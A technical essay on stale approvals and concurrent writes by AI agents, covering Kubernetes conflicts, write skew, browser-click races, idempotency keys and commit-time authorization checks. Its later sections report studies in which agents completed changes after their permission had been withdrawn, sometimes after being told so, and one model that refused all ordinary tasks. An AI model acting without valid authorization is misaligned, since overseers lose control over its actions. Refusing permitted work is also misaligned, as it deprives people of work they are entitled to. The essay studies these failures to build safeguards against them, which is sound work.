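Server-side apply doesn't need a version. The client sends only the fields it needs to set, along with a manager name, and the server records which manager last set each field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, a request to change a field that another manager owns fails with a conflict.

Suppose the runtime uses the name `shop-agent` and owns the field that sets the number of copies, currently three. If a colleague changes the number to zero under another name, ownership moves to the colleague, and the agent's approved change to six fails. It fails even if the colleague has since changed the number back to three, so this check catches the ABA problem.

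But ownership doesn't show when a change happened. If the colleague has owned the field since last year, the agent's request fails even though nothing has changed since the person looked. A change can also go undetected, because two agents that share a manager name can change the same field one after the other without a conflict. Anyone who uses server-side apply through `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool, has the manager name `kubectl` by default.

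After an ownership conflict, a client can force its own value, drop the field from its request, or accept the current value and share ownership. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on objects they own and manage, because a controller may have no way to resolve them. That is poor advice for an agent's runtime, which can ask the person who approved the change. The runtime also has to prevent the agent from switching to a plain update, which never fails because of an ownership conflict.

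### The retry loop

Programs that update Kubernetes objects often handle a 409 with a function called `RetryOnConflict`. More than 5,000 software packages import the library that contains it, according to pkg.go.dev's *retry* page (2026). The function repeats three steps until the write succeeds:

1. Fetch the object.
2. Make the change.
3. Send the update with the version from step 1.

By default it tries up to five times, about 10 milliseconds apart. The library's documentation recommends it for cases where other programs are making unrelated updates to the same object. If one program is adding a label while another changes the number of copies, both changes should survive, and no one needs to be notified of the conflict.

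Now suppose a person loads the screen at 9:10, when `orders` has three copies. At 9:20 a colleague finds that `orders` is charging customers twice and sets the number of copies to zero. At 9:30 the first person, without reloading the screen, approves going from three copies to six. At 9:31 the runtime calls `RetryOnConflict`. It fetches the object, finds zero copies, sets the number to six and sends the update with the current version, which starts the faulty program again.

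No conflict occurred. The loop begins with a fetch, so it has the same flaw as fetching an ETag just before a PUT. A runtime that sent the 9:10 version first and used the loop only after a refusal would get the same result a moment later.

The loop is safe if it also compares the fetched object with what the person saw:

```
retry.RetryOnConflict(retry.DefaultRetry, func() error {
    d, err := deployments.Get(ctx, "orders", metav1.GetOptions{})
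    if err != nil {
        return err
    }
    if *d.Spec.Replicas != 3 {     // the number on the approval screen
        return errStaleApproval    // not a 409, so the loop stops
    }
    *d.Spec.Replicas = 6
    _, err = deployments.Update(ctx, d, metav1.UpdateOptions{})
    return err
})
```

A retry now happens only while the number is still three. Kubernetes' *API Conventions* come close to recommending this. Their main advice after a conflict is to fetch the object again and "apply the changes afresh", but their list of error codes adds that the client should merge its changes only "if still valid according to preconditions".

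### Two valid writes and a wrong result

All of these checks cover only the object the client is writing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure on a live cluster that none of these checks would have caught.

A faulty release had left three services, `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`, running a bad image (the packaged copy of a program that Kubernetes runs). Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a `geo` canary, a second deployment that takes a small share of live traffic so that engineers can try out a release. The canary was supposed to use the same image as `geo`.

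| Time | Event | Image in `geo` | Image in `geo-canary` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | bad | – |
| 4.5 s | B reads the image in `geo` | bad | – |
| 6.1 s | B creates `geo-canary` with that image | bad | bad |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments | good | bad |

Both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the repaired image, because B would have copied it or A would have found the canary and repaired it. The canary had no running copies yet, so nothing would have looked wrong until the next release sent customers to it.

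A version check on each write would have passed, because B created a new object with no earlier version to compare, and nobody else had written to `geo` between A reading it and changing it.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues say neither agent reasoned badly and a stronger model would have done the same. That seems too generous to A. Its final check listed the new canary, but A decided the canary was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image.

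### Write skew

Databases have a close counterpart called write skew, which Hal Berenson and colleagues described in 1995. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) applies their definition to cases where agents' concurrent transactions together break a rule about the data they are changing, although none could have broken it alone.

Suppose a shop has two payment servers and at least one must stay on.

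| Server | Status | Version |
|---|---|---|
| A | on | 1 |
| B | on | 1 |

One agent proposes maintenance on server A, and another proposes it on server B. Two managers open the proposals at 9:10, and each sees that the other server is on and approves. The first write switches off A if row A is still at version 1, and the second switches off B if row B is still at version 1. Both conditions are true, so both servers go off and the shop can no longer take payments. No update was lost, because the writes changed different rows.

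The second write needs a condition that covers both rows:

```
UPDATE servers SET status = 'off', version = version + 1
WHERE name = 'B' AND version = 1
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM servers
              WHERE name = 'A' AND status = 'on');
```

If the first write happened at 9:20 and this one runs at 9:31, it changes nothing, and server B stays on. If both managers click at the same moment, each statement may still read the other server as on. According to a table in *TOKI* (2026), a check for two writes to the same item prevents lost updates, but preventing write skew requires serializability. The condition therefore handles changes made during the minutes a manager spends deciding, while running both writes as SERIALIZABLE transactions handles writes that run within milliseconds of each other.

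### What would have caught the canary

One answer is to check before each write that nothing the agent has read has since changed, as STORM does with files. In the canary run, this check would still have allowed B's write at 6.1 seconds, because `geo` had not changed since B read it. The check needed to refuse A's write at 8.2 seconds, because A had based its repair on a list of deployments and another deployment had since been added.

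Comparing the versions of the three deployments A had chosen would not have been enough, since the canary wasn't one of them. The search itself has to count as something the agent read. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating agents' searches this way. If the write had been refused, A would have listed the deployments again and found a fourth one to repair.

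Waiting for approval could reverse the order. If B's proposal waits half an hour and A repairs `geo` in the meantime, B's write is the outdated one, and rereading `geo` before creating the canary would show this. Both writes need the check because nobody knows in advance which will come second.

Recording everything an agent reads is also difficult. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, S-Bus, which tracked reads through agents' web requests and missed 74% of the reads in one set of programming tasks. Even a complete record would bring back STORM's problem with false blocks.

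The alternative is a condition that `geo-canary` has the same image as `geo`. This condition is short and rarely blocks a write that should go through, but Kubernetes has no request that can test it. Each write covers a single object, a `test` in a patch can check only the object being patched, and there are no transactions across objects. A runtime can read both objects just before writing, but either could change in the short gap before the write. Kubernetes can also run checks on a request before storing it, and these may consult other objects, but the *API Conventions* warn that such checks may not reflect the latest changes to those objects.

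It is probably better to keep checking a rule like this one after the write. A small controller could compare the two images continually and raise an alarm when they differ. An alarm after the write would have been soon enough here, since the canary had no traffic, but it would be too late for the payment servers.

### What it costs to abort or to wait

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues tested locking and optimistic control on ten pairs of tasks, five in a simulated office and five on a live Kubernetes cluster. They designed every pair to conflict, and ran each pair ten times with each method.

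When two agents worked at once with no coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Optimistic control, which restarted an agent after a conflict, caused an average of 0.95 aborts per run. It ran at 0.93 times the speed of doing the tasks one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for). Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run and was only 1.04 times as fast as doing the tasks in sequence.

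The canary task shows where the time went:

| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | good |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad |
| Locking | 53.1 s | good |
| Abort and restart | 63.7 s | good |
| Notify the agent (CoAgent) | 32.8 s | good |

Under locking, both agents began by reading widely, so each held read locks on things the other needed to change. Neither could continue, so the system cancelled B's work and B waited for A to finish. Under optimistic control, B had surveyed the whole cluster at the start, so A's repairs conflicted with B's reads. B lost about 32 seconds of work, although only one field of the canary was wrong.

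These results come from tasks chosen to conflict. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found much lower overhead where conflicts were rarer. Each abort added about one extra generation, or one more round of the model writing its answer. When 9% of attempts aborted, agents used about 10% more tokens. Of three ordinary workflows, only one showed a measurable increase, of about 8%. Khan had expected restarts to add far more overhead. However, an abort in Khan's tests discarded a single step, while one in CoAgent's tests could discard a whole task.

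Locks caused long waits even when no human decision was involved. In tests of *Atomix* (2026), a system that wraps agents' tool calls in transactions, agents waited 1,651 milliseconds per run with one lock over the whole workflow, compared with 635 with Atomix's own method, because the lock made the other agents wait during each model call. A call took about 0.7 seconds, far less than a person takes to decide. Restarting also has a drawback when people are involved, because it can discard approvals they have already given.

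### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent, the system that Lyu, Zhang and colleagues built, neither blocks agents nor restarts them. It works roughly like this:

1. The system puts the agents in a fixed order at the start. In the canary task, A came before B.
2. Both agents work at once, and their writes take effect immediately.
3. When A changes something that B has read, the system sends B a notice with the object's name and new value.
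4. B decides whether the change affects its plan, and corrects whatever depended on the old value.
5. If two writes happen in the wrong order, the system itself undoes and reapplies them, using a reverse operation that each tool prepared before writing.

In the canary task, B received the notice when A repaired `geo`. B read `geo` again, concluded that only the canary's image was affected, and fixed it with one command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's write.

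The fixed order prevents an endless exchange of corrections. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, another must set *y* to half of *x*, and both values start at 8. The first agent sets *x* to 4, the second then sets *y* to 2, the first corrects *x* to 1, and the corrections never end. With a fixed order, notices go only from the first agent to the second, so the agents stop with *x* at 4 and *y* at 2.

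CoAgent holds back actions that have no reverse operation, such as emails and payments, until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

Across the ten pairs of tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the result matches the fixed order, provided that agents make every write through the registered tools and judge every notice correctly. In 5 of the 100 runs, an agent misjudged whether a notice mattered to its task, which is compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 11%. The runs used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and a stronger one would probably do better.

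### Can the agent's judgement replace a second approval?

CoAgent's tests did not include approvals, but the same method could apply to an approved write. If the state changed after approval, the agent would either decide that the change didn't matter or adjust the write, and the runtime would then execute the write under the original approval.

There is a reasonable case for allowing this. Most changes to what an agent has read are irrelevant, and asking a person about each one can cause approval fatigue. The agent has a record of what it read and did, which the person may have forgotten or never seen. Nobody has measured how often people misjudge such changes when they approve a write for the second or third time, and the rate may well be above 5%. Waiting also leaves the bad image on the canary while someone looks for the approver.

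The argument against letting the agent decide whether its own permission still holds is that the organisation required a person's decision because it did not want the agent's judgement to be final. The agent knows what its plan depended on, but it may not know why the person agreed. Its mistakes can also be as hard to notice as a clause missing from a condition. For example, when A's final check missed the canary, the run looked like a success. If each judgement had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an agent that made 20 of them would get at least one wrong 64% of the time.

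Mraz and colleagues take a position between the two. They want agents to resolve conflicts, because models can interpret what a change means, but they argue that the guarantees must come from an ordinary program that behaves the same way whatever the model does. *StateWise* (2026) similarly checks an agent's revised proposal separately, and requires any approval demanded by the organisation's rules before the action.

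For approved writes, this suggests trusting the agent's judgement only when it decides that a change matters. The runtime can then stop the write at once, and the worst outcome is an unnecessary delay. If the agent decides that the change doesn't matter, a programmatic check or the person should confirm it.

Whether the agent's repair needs a new approval then depends on how the original one was worded. If the person approved "create `geo-canary` with image 1.4", a canary with image 1.5 is a new proposal. If they approved "create a canary with whatever image `geo` is running", the repair is what they asked for, and the runtime can confirm it by comparing two fields. With the second wording, the person gives up some control by accepting an image they haven't seen. That may be fine for a canary with no traffic, which an engineer can still correct before the release, but it would be a poor way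 to approve a payment to "whatever account the supplier has on file".

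## Clicks, messages and outside permissions: when the target cannot check

A database can refuse a write whose condition is false, but a button on a web page, an email address or a web server that ignores If-Match accepts the action without checking the condition. The runtime then has to make the check somewhere else, usually just before it acts, so the condition can become false between the check and the action.

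### Clicks on a changing page

A browser agent reads a web page or a screenshot of it, a model chooses the next action, and the browser carries it out. This choice typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, during which an advert can push a button down the page or a price can change. Waiting for a person to approve the click takes even longer.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine cases used pages built for the test, and five used live sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance.

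| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box covers the "Enter" button | 7 of 10 |
| A value | A ticket goes from $500 to $700, and the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes identify a button by its element in the page's code. The others click at screen coordinates, so they hit whatever is there at the time. But identifying the button doesn't help with the ticket, because the "Buy" button is still the same element when the ticket costs $700.

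Some of the failures matter less than others. In two of the live cases, an agent failed if it reported a share or Bitcoin price that was a few seconds out of date, which is hard to avoid and usually harmless.

The defence that Jiang and colleagues built works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads the page, a monitor starts recording changes to its elements, text and layout.
2. The model chooses an action while the monitor runs.
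3. Just before the action, the runtime looks at the record. If it is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the runtime cancels the action and alerts the user.

The monitor was tested on OpenAI's sample agent, with ten runs of each case. Without it, the agent failed in all 14 cases, even when prompted to watch for changes, but it never failed with the monitor in place.

However, the test counted only wrong actions, so an agent that never clicked would also have had a perfect score. The monitor is in effect a version check on the whole page, and the promotions on eBay's front page change by themselves. If a page's adverts change at random every 30 seconds on average, there is a 28% chance of at least one change during ten seconds of planning, and a change is almost certain during a five-minute approval. For an approved click, it would be better to reread the page after the approval and compare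 only the item, the price and the button with what the person saw.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains because the final check and the click are separate commands and the browser reports changes with a slight delay. The researchers ran two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, with page changes timed to fall near the click. Two wrong actions got through in the first test and three in the second. These low rates depend on the model's planning time being hard to predict. If the click were equally likely to come at any moment in a five-second window, a page change within that window would fall into the gap up to 2.6% of the time, so the rate of wrong actions could be higher with another agent or site.

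Only the browser can close this gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it could accept a click with a precondition, such as the button's identity and position, or briefly freeze part of the page. Even then, the check would cover only the page, not the shop's server. If the shop has raised the price but the page hasn't refreshed, the precondition still holds and the order goes through at the new price. A shop can prevent this by having its order form send the price the customer saw and refusing the order if that price is out of date. An agent can't add such a check to someone else's shop, but if the shop has an API with conditional writes, the runtime can use that instead of clicking.

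### Joining the check and the use in one call

The first study of this fault in language-model agents used TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that Lilienthal and Hong released in 2025. There are still few other studies. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers on that subject by topic and found only two on the check-use gap.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second monitored tool calls for risky pairs that GPT-4o had identified beforehand from the tools' descriptions. It found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third, tool fusing, merged each such pair into a single tool.

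With all three in use, the share of runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The starting figure of 12% seems too low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only the faults that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, the fall doesn't show how many faults remained.

Suppose a fused tool looks up an invoice and pays it in one call. The call is atomic only if the tool sends one conditional request, or holds a lock from the read until the write finishes and every other writer respects that lock.

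When a tool fuses the read and the write, a person can't look at the result of the read before the write happens. Someone who approves `pay_invoice(4711)` doesn't see the amount the tool will look up. The tool therefore needs the approved values as arguments, as in `pay_invoice(4711, expected_amount=80)`, and has to refuse if it finds a different amount.

### What an idempotency key prevents

Payments and emails often leave nothing to compare. A payment company doesn't know whether the goods in a shop's order were defective, and a new email has no earlier version.

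Many payment companies do accept an idempotency key, a string that the client sends with a request so that it can safely repeat the request. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the result of the first request and compares later requests that have the same key with it. Suppose a person approves a refund of £80, and the runtime uses the key `approval-512`:

| Situation | Key | Result |
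|---|---|---|
| The reply gets lost and the runtime repeats the request | Same | The saved result, with no second refund |
| The agent changes the amount to £90 and tries again | Same | An error |
| The runtime makes a new key for its second attempt | New | Possibly a second refund |
| Someone finds before the first attempt that the goods were not defective | Not used before | The refund goes through |

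In the last row, Stripe has no earlier request to compare with, and the key contains no information about the order. The key prevents duplicates but does not stop a request based on a stale decision. The third row shows why the key should be tied to the approval rather than to each attempt.

The protection also expires, because Stripe can delete a key after 24 hours and then treats a request with that key as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises clients to retry for at most 24 hours and then find out what happened to the original request. A runtime that queues a failed refund request on Friday and repeats it on Monday could pay the refund twice.

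For an £80 refund, it may be enough for the runtime to reread the order just before sending the payment, although someone can still correct the order while the request is in transit.

### Reserving the right to act

The shop can't make Stripe check the order, but it can make a conditional write to its own database first and pay only if that write succeeds:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refund = 'reserved', refund_key = 'approval-512'
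WHERE id = 88 AND refund = 'none' AND defective = true;
```

If someone has already refunded the order or corrected the defect record, PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 0` and the runtime doesn't pay. Otherwise, the runtime sends the payment and then changes "reserved" to "paid". The reservation starts after the person clicks, so it lasts only as long as the payment takes. Every other program that issues refunds must respect the reservation, and the program that corrects defect records must wait until the payment finishes.

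If the reply to the payment request gets lost, the runtime can't safely release the reservation, because the refund may have gone through. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that keeps the reservation until it knows the outcome. It allows a replacement payment only after the payment company has permanently cancelled the first one, because a request the runtime has given up on may still arrive. In 30 trials in Stripe's test mode, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and processed one replacement.

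AID-Guard also refused a lot of legitimate work. It accepted only calls that exactly matched an approved list, and each only once. Of 48 ordinary tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without AID-Guard and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max completed 42 without it and 25 with it. In 33 of the 38 failures that occurred only with AID-Guard, the agent called a permitted tool with arguments that differed from the approved ones. The list came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so an agent could fail by doing a task in its own way. Fewer tasks would probably fail if a person approved the call the agent actually proposed.

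### Leases and fencing tokens

If the runtime crashes after reserving an order, the order stays reserved until someone clears it. A lease is a reservation that expires by itself, but then a slow program may act after its lease has run out:

| Time | Event | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 9:31:00 | Worker A gets a 30-second lease on order 88 | 33 |
| 9:31:05 | A's machine stalls | |
| 9:31:30 | A's lease expires | |
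| 9:31:40 | Worker B gets a lease and gives the customer store credit | 34 |
| 9:31:50 | A's machine recovers and A sends its refund | 33 |

Checking the clock first doesn't solve this, because A's machine could stall between the check and the refund. The usual solution is a fencing token, a number that rises with each new lease. Each worker sends its number with every write, and the target refuses any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. B's write carried 34, so the target refuses A's refund, which carries 33.

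A fencing token is therefore another precondition that the target must be able to test. A shop can build that test into its own refund service, but usually not into a bank's. With an outside target, an expired lease shouldn't by itself allow a second payment. The next worker first has to find out what happened to the earlier request, as AID-Guard does. The token identifies only the latest worker, so the shop still needs a separate check that the goods were defective.

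### Drafts and delayed sending

Some email services let a program schedule a message and cancel it before it goes out. Until then, the message is a stored record that the runtime can still change, whereas nobody can undo a sent email. Tong and colleagues ran ten trials with one such service, Resend, in which they cancelled a scheduled email and sent one replacement, and no duplicate arrived.

Scheduling an approved email for ten minutes later adds ten minutes to the check-use gap. The delay helps only if a program monitors the order during that time and cancels the email if something relevant changes. Without such a program, sending the email at once would be safer.

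The runtime can instead keep the email as a draft, recheck the order after the approval and then send the email immediately. Since someone may have edited the draft, the runtime should also compare its text, recipients and attachments with what the person approved. The order can still change in the short gap between the recheck and sending, unless the programs that change it have to wait until the email is sent.

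### One broker for every writer

A broker is a single program that holds the only credentials for a mailbox or payment account, so agents, scheduled jobs and employees' tools all send their requests to it. It handles requests about the same order one at a time, checking the order's history, making the payment and recording the result before starting the next. This makes the check and the payment one indivisible step, which the payment company does not offer, as long as changes to the order also go through the broker.

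He and Yu apply the same idea within PostgreSQL. Their system locks special guard rows before it reads, and every writer must lock the same rows before changing protected data.

The weakness in both designs is that a writer can bypass them. A manager who logs in to the payment company's website can issue a refund that the broker doesn't know about. Tong and colleagues keep a list of the credentials and routes that can cause a protected action, but AID-Guard's guarantee applies only if the list is complete, and AID-Guard can't find missing routes by itself. To catch refunds made by hand, the broker can read the payment company's own list of refunds before paying, though it can still miss one made in the short gap between the read and the payment.

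### Permission held in another system

The approval may be stored in a separate service, where a manager can withdraw it without changing the record the agent wants to edit. The record's version stays the same, so If-Match succeeds. Checking the approval service first doesn't fully solve this, because the manager can withdraw approval between the check and the write. When Zheng and colleagues tested such a split check with withdrawals timed to fall just after it, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe.

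*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (first published July 2026) examined lost permission in 54 synthetic tasks. Each task ran once undisturbed and four times with a disturbance, such as an expired approval or a cancelled branch of the work. The agent reached the visible result in 262 of 270 runs, but in 207 of the 216 disturbed runs it made its change after the authorization for it had failed.

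The revised version, by Santos-Grueiro (2026), shows that this result came from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which went ahead even though the test program had explicitly reported that the permission was invalid. Four other models rarely or never did so, but they were often too cautious, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused all 54 undisturbed tasks.

In a newer experiment that is closer to a real approval, the permission or another required fact changed after the agent had read the approval and prepared a change. The table shows how many of each model's 36 runs ended in a completed but unauthorized change.

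| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused some requests. Without a signal, the agents could not discover a withdrawn approval. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT still completed an unauthorized change in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped GPT because GPT used it after the change in 34 runs, whereas Sonnet did so in only 12. Notices worked much better, but they can't stop a write the agent has already sent.

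Santos-Grueiro found similar faults in 17 fixed security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each, an approval didn't properly cover what the product did. In five, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed. Rechecking the approval would help in those twelve only if the check also compared the approved action with the actual one.

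### CommitGuard

The July paper proposed commit-time authorization, the rule that a write needs valid permission at the moment it takes effect, and a monitor called CommitGuard to enforce it. The revised version is called CommitGate. Before a write, it looks for evidence that:

- an approval for this exact write is still in force;
- the facts behind the approval are still current;
- any steps that had to come first are complete;
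- the request matches what the person approved;
- nobody has cancelled the branch of work it belongs to.

CommitGate refuses the write if any required evidence is missing or out of date, or if the evidence does not all belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves a price of 45 when the record is at version 7. The record moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the same price for that version but then withdraws that approval. A program that checked each fact separately would find that the first approval is still in force and the second is for the current version, so it would allow the write even though neither approval meets both conditions.

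CommitGate works only if the services that hold the approvals and records supply signed evidence, someone lists the facts that matter, and every protected write goes through the check. The target must also test the permission in the same step as the write.

If the approvals and the records belong to different services, CommitGate uses a reservation. The approval service issues a single-use permit for one exact write, with a record version and an expiry time. The record's service then checks the permit, marks it as used and makes the change in one step. Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler checks, and every repetition gave the same result:

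| When the manager withdraws the approval | If-Match | Ask again, then write | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last check | Written | Refused | Refused |
| After the last check | Written | Written | Refused |

In the last row, the manager withdrew the approval before the approval service had issued the permit. Once issued, a permit stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. The expiry time therefore limits how long a withdrawal can take to have effect, but a very short one blocks legitimate writes. In tests on one cloud machine with sixteen programs writing to different records, 95.5% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within one second. A delay of up to one second is probably acceptable for most approved writes.

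An outside email or payment service usually can't check such a permit. A broker can check it and mark it as used just before sending the request, but a manager who withdraws the approval after that is too late.

Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do after a refusal. GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results after someone silently withdrew permission to publish to the live site. A server that checked only the state of the code accepted all 12 attempts, and one that also checked the permission accepted none. After the refusals, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 cases and stopped in the other. Their instructions had named the test site as the fallback, so they didn't have to guess what was still allowed.
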